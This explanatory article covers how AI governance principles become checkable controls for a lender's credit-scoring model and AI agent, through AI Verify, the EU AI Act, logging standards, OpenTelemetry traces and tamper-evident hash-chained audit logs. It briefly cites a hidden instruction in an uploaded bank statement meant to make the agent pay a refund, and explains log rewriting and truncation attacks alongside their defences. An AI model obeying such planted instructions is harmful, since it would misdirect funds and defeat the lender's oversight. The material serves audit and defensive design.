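# Turning AI governance principles into technical mechanisms: transparency, explainability, repeatability and security in deployed systems

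## How a principle becomes something that can be checked

AI governance principles are general statements of what an AI system and the organisation that runs it should be like. Governments, international bodies and companies have published heavily overlapping lists of them, which often include transparency, explainability, repeatability and security, usually alongside safety, fairness and accountability. A principle sets an aim without saying how to reach it, so it is easy to agree on but hard to check. An inspector cannot check whether a running system is transparent until somebody has decided what the operator must disclose, to whom, and which record would show that the disclosure happened.

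Voluntary frameworks, such as Singapore's AI Verify, break each governance principle into steps that a company can check off. Laws, especially the European Union's AI Act, turn some of the same principles into duties with deadlines and penalties.

### A lender with two AI systems

A lender might use AI in two places. A scoring model reads each loan application (income, existing debts, payment history) and recommends approving or refusing it. An agent, which is a program driven by a language model that acts by calling tools, collects missing documents, writes to applicants and issues small refunds. The scoring model only produces recommendations, so its errors are scattered among thousands of ordinary-looking cases and someone has to look for them. The agent's errors are actions, such as emailing one applicant's bank statement to another or refunding the same fee twice, so each has a time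 and a recipient.

Responsibility for these systems depends on two legal roles, provider and deployer, which the European Union's *Article 12* defines alongside the AI Act's rule on logs. A provider develops an AI system, or commissions one, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority. If a software company sells the lender its scoring model, the company is the provider and the lender is the deployer. If the lender trains the model itself and puts it into service under its own name, it holds both roles. A deployer who meets certain criteria also takes on a provider's obligations, according to *Obligations on deployers*, a guide by the law firm Taylor Wessing.

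The split matters for evidence as much as for liability. The software company has the training data and test results. The lender has the applications, the letters and the cases in which a credit officer overruled the model. An auditor who visits only the lender may find no record of the model's training.

### From principle to evidence

Two steps lie between a principle and a fact that somebody can verify. The first is a requirement, which restates the principle as something an organisation could fail to do. The second is a control, the specific technical or organisational measure that serves the requirement. The control produces evidence, which is a record, test result or document that a third party can examine to check a claim about the system.

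Suppose the lender starts from transparency. Its requirement might be to tell every refused applicant that a model influenced the decision and which factors weighed most. As a control, the agent drafts a letter from the factors stored with the score, and the case-handling software keeps the file open until the letter has been sent. The evidence consists of the letters, delivery records and stored scores, which an auditor can compare case by case.

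Each step loses part of the original principle. The requirement covers refused applicants but not those who got a loan on worse terms. The control ensures that a letter is sent, but an accurate letter can still baffle the applicant. The evidence can also vary in strength under the same name. Many frameworks would accept as "documentary evidence" either a written policy on refusal letters, which shows that the lender meant to send them, or a random sample of March refusals with each letter attached, which shows that it did.

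The end product is assurance, meaning justified confidence in a stated claim. The Central Digital and Data Office's *How do we test and assure AI in government* (2025) usefully separates three activities for British departments. Testing produces evidence, evaluation interprets it in context, and assurance gives confidence that a system, or a change to it, is ready. The claim has to come first, and it has to be specific enough to check, which "the lender is transparent" is not. An auditor can be fairly sure, for example, that every applicant refused in March received a letter naming the main factors.

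### What the four words mean

Frameworks define the principles differently, so the same word can lead to quite different checks. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework For Traditional and Generative AI* defines each principle and is a good baseline.

Transparency there means responsible disclosure to the people an AI system affects, in this case the loan applicants, so that they can understand the outcome. In the AI Act, *Article 13* (consolidated text, European Commission) instead requires providers to design high-risk systems so that deployers, here the lender's credit officers, can interpret the output and use it appropriately. A software company could meet that duty in full with a good manual that applicants never see. Taylor Wessing notes that deployers have a separate duty to tell people when they use high-risk AI in decisions about them.

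The Foundation defines explainability as the ability to assess the factors behind a system's decision, along with its overall behaviour, outcomes and implications. This covers two different tasks, explaining why one applicant was refused and describing how the model treats applicants in general. The Foundation lists explainability as a principle of its own but also calls it a component of transparency, so the two overlap. For example, telling applicants which factors led to a decision counts as a transparency check. Under the AI Act, Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of individual decisions that rest on high-risk systems such as credit scoring. Article 13 requires the provider's instructions for use to describe, "where applicable", the system's capabilities to provide information relevant to explaining its output. The words "where applicable" leave a good deal of room for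 a system that has no such capabilities.

The Foundation's third heading, "Repeatability / Reproducibility", combines two properties that are better kept apart. Repeatability in the narrow sense means that a system performs its functions consistently, under stated conditions, over a period of time. For the lender, the same application scored twice by the same version of the model should get the same score. Reproducibility means that an independent party can produce the same results from similar inputs, so an outsider with the right records should be able to arrive at that score too. The checklist's repeatability check consists of running the model several times and seeing whether the outputs stay within limits the system's owner accepts, so the owner decides what counts as "the same". For a credit score, those limits could allow no variation. For the agent's letters they have to be looser,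 since two differently worded requests for a payslip may both be fine.

Security means protecting an AI system, its data and its infrastructure from unauthorised access, disclosure, modification, destruction or disruption. It applies the standard goals of information security (confidentiality, integrity and availability) to models and training data as well as to servers. Security overlaps with robustness, which the Foundation defines as resilience against attack and manipulation, and sound behaviour when an input is unexpected. For example, an applicant might upload a bank statement containing a hidden instruction for the agent to pay out a refund. One team may file that under security and another under robustness, so an assessor who checks only one heading could miss it. The AI Act avoids this problem by covering accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in a single article.

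### AI Verify: the chain as a checklist

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and its Personal Data Protection Commission launched a trial version of AI Verify on 25 May 2022 and opened its source code in June 2023. Companies use it voluntarily, mostly to assess themselves. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework*, it has four elements. Principles are the eleven aims, outcomes are the results a company should want under each principle, processes are the steps that lead to those results, and evidence is the material that validates the steps. Outcomes and processes roughly correspond to requirements and controls in the chain above.

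One transparency check shows the format. The outcome is that end users and other affected people receive the information they need about the system at suitable points. When an AI system makes or materially influences a decision, the process is to tell those people which factors led to it and whether a machine made it in whole or in part. The evidence is documentary proof of that communication. The Foundation's sample wording, "You are being shown this product because you bought this item," is like a web shop's. The company then ticks yes, no or not applicable, and may add an explanation. A lender, for example, could tick yes and cite its refusal letters as evidence.

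The number of checks varies widely between the four principles.

| Principle | Checks on the Foundation's website | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 15 | Policies, notices to users, published descriptions of the system |
| Explainability | 1 | A document giving the reasons for the choice of model |
| Reproducibility | 10 | Version records, logs, write-ups of test runs |
| Security | 14 | Staff training records, risk assessments, access-control documents, log files |

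These numbers appear to describe the checklist for generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. In the PDF edition, explainability has two checks for a traditional model such as the lender's scorer and one for a generative system such as its agent. Reproducibility has twelve for traditional models and ten for generative systems. The PDF also lists 13 transparency checks for generative AI, while the website lists 15. More importantly, the numbers only count things to document. Explainability has the shortest list of the four but is arguably the hardest to achieve. The Foundation concedes that explaining how a black-box model reached a particular output may be impossible, and suggests relying on accountability and clear communication in such cases.

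For some principles, the evidence comes from running the model. The Future of Privacy Forum's *AI Verify* describes the original version of AI Verify, in which fairness, explainability and robustness had technical tests as well as document checks, transparency and repeatability had only document checks, and security had no assessment yet. The AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 Features*, the documentation for the current software toolkit, keeps the same three technical tests. The user loads a model file and a dataset, and the toolkit tests the model without examining its internal workings. The fairness test compares error rates between groups, the explainability test estimates how much each input contributes to the predictions, and the robustness test measures accuracy on the original data and on data the toolkit has deliberately disturbed.

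The lender could put its scoring model through all of this, since the toolkit handles tabular data such as loan applications. It would learn, for instance, how strongly payment history affects the predictions, but not whether that effect is acceptable. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Governance Testing Framework and Toolkit*, a leaflet on the earlier release, states that there is no pass or fail, and the Future of Privacy Forum adds that a company's use of AI Verify does not guarantee a system free of risk or bias.

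The same leaflet ruled out testing generative AI. On 29 May 2025 the authority extended the framework to cover it, adding checks such as labels that tell users they are dealing with a machine. A separate toolkit, Project Moonshot, runs tests on language models. The framework names it for safety, robustness and fairness, none of which is among the four principles at issue here. For a generative system, the PDF edition labels no check under transparency, explainability, reproducibility or security as "technical testing", so the agent's results on those four would rest entirely on documents. Under the one explainability check, a company should record why it chose a less explainable model and apply explanation techniques such as counterfactual prompts, which change an input to see how the output shifts. But the evidence listed for this check covers only the rationale, risks and trade-offs behind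 the choice of model, so a lender could supply all of it without explaining anything the agent did.

A document can still report a real test. The repeatability check calls for "internal documentation of physical testing", and the security checks call for log files and results from tests before release. But an outsider who reads these documents has to trust that the company ran the test properly, and the remedy is to have an outsider run it again. The AI Verify Foundation has since launched an accreditation programme for independent AI testing firms.

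Singapore also has a framework for AI agents, systems that plan and act with some autonomy. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the authority issued it in January 2026 and updated it on 20 May. The framework starts with assessing and limiting risks, which seems the right first step for a program that can issue refunds.

### The EU AI Act: the chain as law

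The AI Act sorts systems by risk and reserves its heaviest duties for the high-risk class. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, gives credit scoring that denies people a loan as an example, so the lender's scoring model clearly belongs in that class. The agent is harder to classify. Chasing a missing payslip is not credit scoring, but writing summaries that shape the credit officer's decision might come close to it, and the classification would depend heavily on the agent's intended purpose.

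Four articles of the European Union's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), address most of what the four principles cover for high-risk systems. Article 12, on record-keeping, requires providers to build systems that can log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people to spot risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system in use. Article 13, which sets out the duty towards deployers described earlier, requires the instructions for use to state, among other things, the system's purpose and limitations, foreseeable circumstances that could create risks, the maintenance it needs and, where relevant, how to collect and interpret the logs. Article 14, on human oversight, matches none of the four principles by name but depends on all of them in practice, since a credit officer can hardly overrule a recommendation sensibly without understanding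 it. Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the provider must state in the instructions the levels against which it tested the system.

Repeatability is the only one of these principles without its own article. Article 12 comes closest by requiring traceability, but being able to trace what a system did doesn't guarantee that it will give the same answer again.

The duties in Articles 12 to 15 do not yet bind the lender or its supplier. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its high-risk rules for stand-alone systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which is dated 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July. The high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. The National Law Review confirms that these uses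 include credit assessment. For AI inside products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and toys, the rules apply from 2 August 2028.

Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. Articles 12 to 15 set requirements but largely leave the choice of controls open, and standards should fill that gap. The most valuable are harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request and whose references the Commission publishes in the EU's Official Journal. If a high-risk system conforms to such a standard, the law presumes that it meets the requirements, but only the requirements that the standard covers. This presumption of conformity spares the provider from arguing every point from scratch.

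The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing with updates to October 2026, reports that the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to produce the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extension to August 2025. By October 2026 there was only one harmonised standard, EN 18286. The two bodies adopted it on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October.

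EN 18286 concerns the provider's organisation. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a standard for any sector on setting up and maintaining a quality management system, the procedures by which a company controls its own work. Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, written while the standard was still a draft, linked the hoped-for presumption of conformity to Article 17, the Act's rule on quality management. Companies cannot simply use ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 international standard for AI management systems, instead. According to Smith, the EU's AI Office judged that it did not fully match the final Act, so it is not part of the harmonised set. The Commission has not yet requested standards for general-purpose models, such as the language model under the lender's agent, and the code of practice it recommends in the meantime carries no presumption of conformity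 either.

A company that sells scoring models to lenders can therefore earn a presumption of conformity today for its quality management. No harmonised standard yet covers logs, instructions, human oversight or model security, so the company has to choose its own controls for these and justify them with its own evidence.

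## What an AI system should log

A log is a set of entries, each recording the time, source and content of one event. It is usually the first control worth building, because explanations, version checks and audits all rely on it. The designer has to choose which events to record and what to write down about each one, because if the log recorded everything the lender's two systems do, the lender would have to store and search it all and protect a great deal of personal data.

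### The purposes in Article 12

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act gives little direct help with that choice. It requires automatic logging and names the purposes the records must serve, but it sets a minimum list of what to record only for remote biometric identification, such as picking faces out of a crowd. That list has four items: the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Credit scoring has no such list, so the company that supplies the lender's model has to work out what to log from the purposes.

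One purpose of logging is to identify when the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification. For a credit-scoring model, the risk is mostly to fundamental rights, such as the right to non-discrimination. The log should therefore hold enough about each application to show, for example, that refusals among applicants over 60 doubled after an update. A substantial modification is a change after release that the provider did not foresee in its original conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Using a model sold for personal loans to set credit-card limits could well count, but the log will show this only if each entry names the product.

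Logs must also support post-market monitoring, the provider's review of how its system performs after release. This is awkward for credit. Nobody knows whether a score was accurate until the borrower repays or defaults, perhaps two years later, and that fact turns up in the lender's accounts. So each entry needs an identifier that lets someone join the score to the outcome. (A refused applicant never produces an outcome, and no log can fill that gap.)

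The remaining purpose is monitoring by the deployer. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the lender to monitor the system against the instructions for use. If the lender has reason to think the system may present a risk, it must tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and stop using the system. Financial institutions that follow the governance rules in EU financial services law count as having met the monitoring duty. This provision probably covers the lender.

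Article 19 of the EU AI Act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires providers to keep automatically generated logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months. Article 26(6) puts the same duty on deployers. Other law, especially data protection law, can set a different period. Financial institutions must keep the logs with the records that financial services law already requires.

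Each duty covers only the logs under that party's control. If the lender calls the scoring model over the internet, the supplier may hold the detailed logs while the lender has little more than the scores, so their contract should specify which logs each must keep. Six months is short for a loan, since an applicant may take longer to suspect an error. Compliance can also be hard to show. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often cannot prove that the policies cover a particular AI system.

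### Two draft standards

Two draft standards translate the purposes into technical requirements. The international draft, ISO/IEC 24970, describes AI logging in general. The European draft, prEN 18229-1, refers to the international text and ties it to the AI Act. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that the European draft contains the annex on which a presumption of conformity would rest.

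Neither standard appears to be out yet. DIN's German project page, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), and StandICT.eu's undated listing, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, both show ISO/IEC 24970 at the final draft stage, which it reached in spring 2026. prEN 18229-1 went to national standards bodies for comment on 28 May 2026, and CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* gives 30 May 2027 as the planned publication date. Publication then would leave suppliers of credit-scoring systems about six months before the high-risk rules apply to them.

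CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) contains an earlier draft of the international standard, on which national bodies could vote until February 2026, so details may have changed since. In this draft, the provider decides, based on risk, which events the system should detect, which of those are relevant, and which relevant ones to log. The lender's case-handling software, for instance, might detect every click by a credit officer, treat opening a document as relevant, and log it only when a decision follows.

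Three kinds of trigger can then cause the system to write an entry:

- **Operation** covers software errors, outlier inputs, possible attacks, and users' requests and their outcomes. An application with a monthly income of €900,000 would be an outlier.
- **Automated monitoring** covers findings by other software that watches the system, such as unwanted bias, an adversarial attack, inputs outside the intended domain, or model drift (a gradual loss of fit between a model and the cases it meets).
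- **Human oversight** covers interventions and audits by people, such as a credit officer overruling a recommendation.

An entry can contain a timestamp, a source identifier, an event code, a severity level and a payload (the data itself). For errors, VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German engineering association, adds that the log must record how the system handled the failure, including retries, fallbacks, escalation and recovery. For example, if the scoring model fails to respond and the software refuses the applicant using a simple income rule instead, a log that recorded only "error, resolved" would not show that the refusal came from the rule.

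The draft recommends a timestamp on each entry, which must be as accurate as it needs to be for the event. Accuracy to the nearest second is probably enough for a loan, provided the clocks agree. If the clock on the officer's computer is three seconds behind the scoring server's, the log may show the officer overruling a score before it was produced. Entries should also appear in the order the events happened, where technically feasible, and a reader must be able to work out the time zone.

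The documentation may be the most valuable part for an auditor. The provider must explain and justify its criteria for deciding which events are relevant and which of them to log. It must do the same for the accuracy of its timestamps, its limits on memory, storage and processing power, and any privacy constraints. It must also specify what happens when logging fails, for example because the log's memory is full. An auditor who finds no entries for scores close to the approval limit can then look up the reason and challenge it. The draft rightly acknowledges that developers cannot fully know what matters until a system is running, and its European counterpart has a clause on reassessing the choice of events.

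CEN's European draft defines an event as a change of state or circumstances, including an expected change that fails to occur. Under that definition, a lender's failure to send an expected refusal letter is an event. Ordinary software records what it does, so the lender would need a separate check that looks for refusals without letters and logs each one.

The same draft defines traceability fairly narrowly in the context of Article 12. It means that an authority or the provider can reconstruct enough of the system's functioning from the logs to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A supplier could achieve this with version numbers, product codes and some operating data, but these would not explain why the lender turned an applicant down. A lender that wants to use its log to answer applicants as well as inspectors should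 therefore record more than this definition requires.

How much traceability a system needs depends on the harm it could do. The characteristics of each hazardous situation the provider has identified determine which extra requirements apply. For example, if the harm is irreversible, the provider must retain logs until people can identify the harm and attribute it. A wrongful loan refusal may count as irreversible, because even if the lender later grants the loan, the house the applicant wanted may have gone to another buyer. If the provider accepts that reasoning, keeping logs for six months will not be enough.

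### How running systems collect the data

Most of this data already passes through monitoring tools that engineers use to keep software running. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, provides a common format for it. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start and an end. Spans that belong to the same request form a trace, in which each span points to the one that started it. Attributes are named values on a span, such as the name of a model. When the lender's agent handles a new payslip, the trace might contain a model call, a tool call that reads the file, a second model call and a tool call that updates the application.

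OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* sets standard names for the attributes recorded about model calls and grades them by importance. Only the type of operation and the provider's name are always required. The model's name, the conversation identifier and any random seed are required when available. It recommends recording settings such as temperature, which controls how much the output varies, and counts of tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. Recording the prompt, the reply and the system instructions is opt-in, with a warning that messages are likely to contain personal data.

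A lender using a tool with these defaults would have a record that its agent called a model at 10:31, sent 2,400 tokens and received 180, but no record of what the agent told the applicant. The defaults make sense for engineers, who mostly care about speed, cost and failures, but anyone who needs the log as evidence has to turn on content logging.

The conventions also record both the model the software requested and the model that produced the response. In OpenTelemetry's examples, these are `gpt-4` and the dated version `gpt-4-0613`. Without the second name, nobody could tell later whether the agent's behaviour changed because the vendor had switched the model behind the requested name. The provider's name can also be misleading, since an intermediary may pass the call to another company's model.

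A companion document, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, extends the format to agents. All of these conventions are still in "Development" status. In June 2026 the project moved them to a separate repository, which Rubinlake's *OpenTelemetry for GenAI Observability* described as having no tagged release yet. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, considers the core concepts settled but warns that attribute names may still change. Older tools also keep their old names by default, so two parts of the lender's system could record the same thing under different names. The lender should store the version of the conventions with each entry so that somebody reading the record in 2030 can interpret it.

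### Debugging logs and audit records

Debugging logs and audit records contain much of the same data, but their readers need different things from it. An engineer reads a debugging log within days to find out why the agent is slow, while an outsider may read an audit record years later to check a claim about one applicant.

To save money, engineers often keep only a sample of traces, perhaps one in a hundred, plus all the errors. This works for measuring delays but not for investigating refusals, because a wrongful refusal usually looks like a normal, successful request. Engineers also change the level of detail when they investigate a fault, and delete old data when the disk fills up. An audit record needs a stable format, a fixed retention period and protection against later edits, commonly through hash chains. It also needs to be understandable to an outsider. "Timeout on scorer-2" may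 be enough for the engineer, but an auditor needs to know that the officer decided without a score.

*TRACCIA* (Naik, Saroj and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar line between observability, which describes what a system did, and governance, which sets what it should do. It argues that raw monitoring data lacks structure, durability and cryptographic verification. It proposes Traccia, a platform that converts OpenTelemetry traces into tamper-resistant records and maps them to several articles of the AI Act, including 12, 19 and 26(6). Naik, Saroj and colleagues are describing their own product, and labelling a trace with Article 12 does not make the trace adequate. But the basic design is sensible. A company can collect the data once and send it to two stores, a sampled one for engineers and a complete one for audit.

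### One refusal, field by field

Suppose an applicant asks for a loan in March 2028. The agent reads her payslip and enters her income, the scoring model recommends refusal, and a credit officer confirms it. The lender then writes one log entry for the refusal, combining the results of these steps. The feature values are the inputs to the scoring model. A fingerprint is a short string computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file.

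| Field | What the entry holds | Question it answers later |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 2028-03-07T10:42:17+01:00 | Which model, instructions and rules were in force? |
| Identifiers | Case 20815, trace 7f3a | Which other records belong to this refusal? |
| Source and event code | Case-handling software, "loan refused", severity normal | Is this case included in the March refusals? |
| Scoring model version | 4.2.1, with the fingerprint of the model file | Is this the version that the supplier tested and released? |
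| Feature values | Gross monthly income €2,150, monthly debt payments €640, one missed payment | Did the model work from correct facts? |
| Agent's model and prompt | Model requested, model that answered, instruction template 18, full messages | What did the lender tell the agent to do? |
| Retrieved documents | February payslip and the lender's income guide, each with a fingerprint | Which texts did the agent work from? |
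| Tool calls | Payslip reader returned gross €2,900 and net €2,150; agent entered €2,150 | What did the agent do, and where did an error enter? |
| Output | Default risk 31%, limit 25%, recommendation to refuse, main factors income and debt payments | Why did the model recommend refusal, and does the letter match? |
| Human decision | Officer 114 opened the case at 10:41:37, did not open the payslip, confirmed at 10:42:17, no override | Did a person review the case, and on what basis? |

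Eight months later another bank approves the same loan, and the applicant complains. The output field shows that income weighed heavily in the refusal. The feature values list her gross income as €2,150, but her payslip shows €2,900. The tool calls show that the payslip reader returned both figures and the agent copied the net one into the field for gross income. The model version matches the one the supplier released, so a faulty update is an unlikely cause.

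The lender can also use the logged prompt to find other applications that may have the same error. If template 18 included an instruction for the agent to enter "monthly income" but didn't specify which kind, the lender can search for every application that used the template and check those too. The entry doesn't show whether the right income would have changed the result, so the lender has to run the model again with €2,900 to find out.

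If the lender had logged only the model's inputs and output, the refusal would have looked sound, because an income of €2,150 did lead to a risk of 31%, which is over the limit.

Ordinary logs are most likely to lack the last field. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, argues that logging inputs, outputs, tool calls, versions and errors is not enough where people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody really exercises. The refusal fits that description. An entry reading "reviewed by officer 114" would have looked like human oversight, while the fuller entry shows a 40-second review without the payslip. Timings are weak evidence, though, because an experienced officer may need only 40 seconds for a clear case, and officers who know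 they are being timed can leave files open for longer.

OpenTelemetry's conventions for model calls would define much of the agent's half of the table. The lender would have to define its own fields for the scoring model's feature values and the officer's decision, which were two of the most important fields in this case.

### What logging costs

CEN's draft of the international standard acknowledges that logging adds cost and complexity and can slow a system down. To estimate the storage needed, suppose the agent makes 20 model calls on a case, and each adds 500 tokens to the conversation. Every call sends the whole history again, so a log of the full inputs holds 500 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 105,000 tokens, or about 420 kilobytes at four bytes per token. If the lender stores each message once and refers back to it, the total falls to 10,000 tokens, or about 40 kilobytes. At 1,000 cases a day,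 the log of full inputs grows by only about 150 gigabytes a year. That much storage is cheap, but the log holds each message about ten times on average, and the lender has to protect and eventually delete every copy of a payslip.

Faster logging risks losing entries. The software can wait until each entry is safely in storage before it moves on, but this delays every step. It can also hold entries in memory and write them in batches, which is faster but loses the latest ones in a crash. A reasonable compromise for the agent would be to wait for the entry to be stored before issuing a refund, since a missing entry could leave money unaccounted for, and to batch the rest.

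### Logging and personal data

Logging conflicts most seriously with data protection. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation limits personal data to what a stated purpose requires, and forbids organisations from keeping it in identifiable form for longer than that purpose requires. Most of the fields that make the refusal entry good evidence are also sensitive. They include a person's income, debts and missed payments, and a minute-by-minute record of an employee at work.

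Redaction removes values before they reach the log. An older version of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations* required tools that capture prompts to let users turn the capture off, and listed privacy first among the reasons. Turning it off altogether is crude because it also removes values needed to investigate errors. If the lender had redacted every amount, nobody could have found the error in the refusal. It makes more sense to keep the income figures and remove values that investigators are unlikely to need, such as the applicant's bank account and tax numbers.

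Hashed values allow comparison without keeping the original. A hash function turns any value into a fixed-length string. The same value always gives the same string, and nobody can directly reverse it. Hashing works well for the payslip, because if the applicant later produces the file, the lender can check that it is the one the agent read. Short or predictable values are easy to guess, however. There are only 10,000 whole-euro incomes below €10,000, so anyone with the hashes can hash every possible income and check for a match in a fraction of a second. Mixing a secret key into the calculation prevents this as long as the key stays secret, but the result generally remains personal data while the lender can link it to a person.

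Different log fields can be kept for different periods. The lender might keep debugging traces for 30 days, the agent's full messages until the period for complaints ends, and the model version, scores and decisions for as long as financial services law requires. According to VDE's summary, only logs needed for legal or regulatory purposes should go into long-term storage, and formal rules should determine who may read, write or delete them. Third parties, such as an outside auditor, may receive logs only if they have permission and can guarantee that they will store the logs securely and delete them when no longer needed.

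Limited retention conflicts with the European draft's rule on irreversible harm, which requires logs to last until people can identify and attribute the harm. Discrimination in lending may take years of decisions to show up in the statistics. To detect it, the lender could keep coarse values, such as age bands and income bands without names, and delete the detailed entries earlier. The system should log each deletion with the date, the range of records and the rule that required it. Otherwise an auditor who finds a gap cannot tell whether the records expired on schedule or somebody removed them.

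## Keeping logs intact and complete

A log is weak evidence if the people whose work it covers can edit it. The lender's engineers control the servers that store the log, and one of them might want to hide a duplicate refund from an auditor. Software can't reliably stop someone with that much access from changing a file, but it can make the log tamper-evident, so that a later change leaves a mismatch that a reader can find.

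### Chaining the entries

The usual method is a hash chain, in which each entry carries a fingerprint computed from the entry itself and from the fingerprint before it. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, writes the fingerprint of entry number i essentially as

hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ || eᵢ)

where eᵢ is the entry in a fixed text format, || joins two strings end to end, and SHA-256 is a widely used hash function. The chain starts from a fixed value, h₀.

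Suppose the lender's agent pays the same refund twice, and the log holds three entries. The fingerprints below are made up and have four characters instead of the 64 in a real one.

| Entry | Content | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:41, agent reads payslip, case 20815 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 10:44, agent refunds €450, case 20790 | b93a |
| 3 | 10:47, agent refunds €450, case 20790 | 24f0 |

An engineer changes the amount in entry 2 to €45. A verifier joins 7c1e, the fingerprint of entry 1, to the new text and computes e058, which does not match the b93a in the log. The engineer can replace b93a with e058, but the fingerprint of entry 3 depends on that of entry 2, so the verifier now computes 6d17 there instead of the logged 24f0. To hide the change, the engineer must also recompute every later fingerprint, which takes moments because SHA-256 is public and fast. The chain then verifies again,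 but it ends in 6d17 instead of 24f0, so only someone who kept a copy of the old final fingerprint can detect the change.

Deleting entry 3, which records the second refund, is even easier. The verifier checks 7c1e and b93a, both match, and the log ends there, so it passes. Numbering the entries doesn't expose the deletion, because the remaining entries are still numbered 1 and 2, with no gap.

*BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a control layer for AI agents that design genomes, explains why a chain doesn't reveal that entries have been cut from the end of a log. If a chain is valid, so is every shorter chain made of its first entries, so a truncated log looks the same as one that was always short. The paper acknowledges that, because one administrator controls both the log and the verifier in that system, the chain catches accidental damage and edits by unprivileged users but not a rewrite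 by the administrator. Including a secret key in the calculation helps protect against someone who can write to the log but doesn't have the key.

These weaknesses have long been known. Shaw traces hash-chained audit logs back at least to work by Schneier and Kelsey in 1999, and notes that Ma and Tsudik named the "truncation attack" in a 2009 paper.

### Checkpoints held by another party

The remedy for both the rewrite and the truncation is to give a checkpoint, consisting of the latest fingerprint and the number of entries, to somebody the lender doesn't control. A regulator who holds the checkpoint "3 entries, ending in 24f0" can detect both the altered chain and the shortened one.

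Many designs first combine a batch of entries into a Merkle tree. The software fingerprints each entry, joins the fingerprints in pairs, fingerprints each pair, and repeats this until a single value, the root, is left. With H for the hash function, the root of four entries is

H( H( H(e₁) || H(e₂) ) || H( H(e₃) || H(e₄) ) )

To prove that entry 3 belongs to the batch, the lender gives the auditor entry 3, the fingerprint of entry 4 and the joint fingerprint of entries 1 and 2. The auditor recomputes the root from these and compares it with the checkpoint. For a batch of 100,000 entries, the proof needs only 17 fingerprints, because each one doubles the number of entries covered and 17 doublings cover 131,072. The auditor can therefore check one applicant's refusal without reading anybody else's.

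Most of these designs follow Certificate Transparency. *RFC 9162* (RFC Editor, 2021) specifies its second version. Certificates confirm the identity of websites, and public logs list them so that anybody can spot one that an authority issued wrongly. Each log publishes signed tree heads, which contain the root and size of its tree. It must also be able to produce consistency proofs, which show that a later tree contains everything in an earlier one, in the same order. Shaw's system builds its checkpoints in this style. Website certificates are public and many outsiders watch their logs, but a lender's private log has no outside watchers unless the lender arranges for them.

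Several kinds of service could act as the outside party. Racioppi (2026), in *Mandato*, plans to have a qualified trust service timestamp the checkpoints, which would give them a presumption of integrity under EU law, though there are no measurements of the design yet. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) puts the current fingerprint into every signed request an agent sends, so each service that receives a request also gets a checkpoint. The lender's payment processor would then hold a checkpoint for every refund.

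*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) publishes each root on a public blockchain. The recorder adds about 48 microseconds per event, and publishing costs $2.30 per 100,000 events with a checkpoint every 100 events. A lender that logged 20,000 events a day would pay about 46 cents a day and publish a checkpoint every seven minutes on average. The paper describes write-once storage as sufficient for internal audits, and suggests that a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler for parties who have already agreed on an auditor. A blockchain makes sense mainly for organisations that have no intermediary they both trust, and a lender and its regulator can usually agree on one.

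All of these schemes leave the newest entries exposed until the next checkpoint. In the logs that Shaw exported, up to several hundred events at a time had no checkpoint yet, and Racioppi concedes that an operator could suppress records during this window. More frequent checkpoints shorten the window but add overhead.

### Recording before answering

Checkpoints protect a log's integrity, meaning that nobody has altered the recorded entries. A log is complete if it contains every event it should, and *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) treats completeness as a separate condition for checking claims about an agent. A log can become incomplete without any bad intent, for example when a crash erases entries still waiting to be stored.

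Shaw tested a system built to prevent this, the policy decision point in Oathpost, a product for controlling agents. A policy decision point is a service that checks an agent's proposed action against written rules and decides whether to allow it, deny it or ask a person. Oathpost's commits each decision to a hash chain in a database before returning it. If it can't, it returns an error instead of the decision.

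The agent's own software then either refuses the action (fail-closed mode) or lets it run and writes a marker to a local file to show that it ran without a decision (fail-open mode). Oathpost defaults to fail-open, so a lender that wants no refund without a record would have to change the setting.

The experiment had 70 runs of 75 seconds each, five for each of 13 kinds of fault and five with no fault. Requests arrived at an average of 30 a second. In most runs the fault began after 20 seconds and ended after 40. The faults included crashing or freezing the database, cutting or slowing the network to it, filling up its storage, and killing the decision point. Every request had a unique identifier, and the client kept its own record of the answers it received. After each run, a separate checker compared the client's record with the chain.

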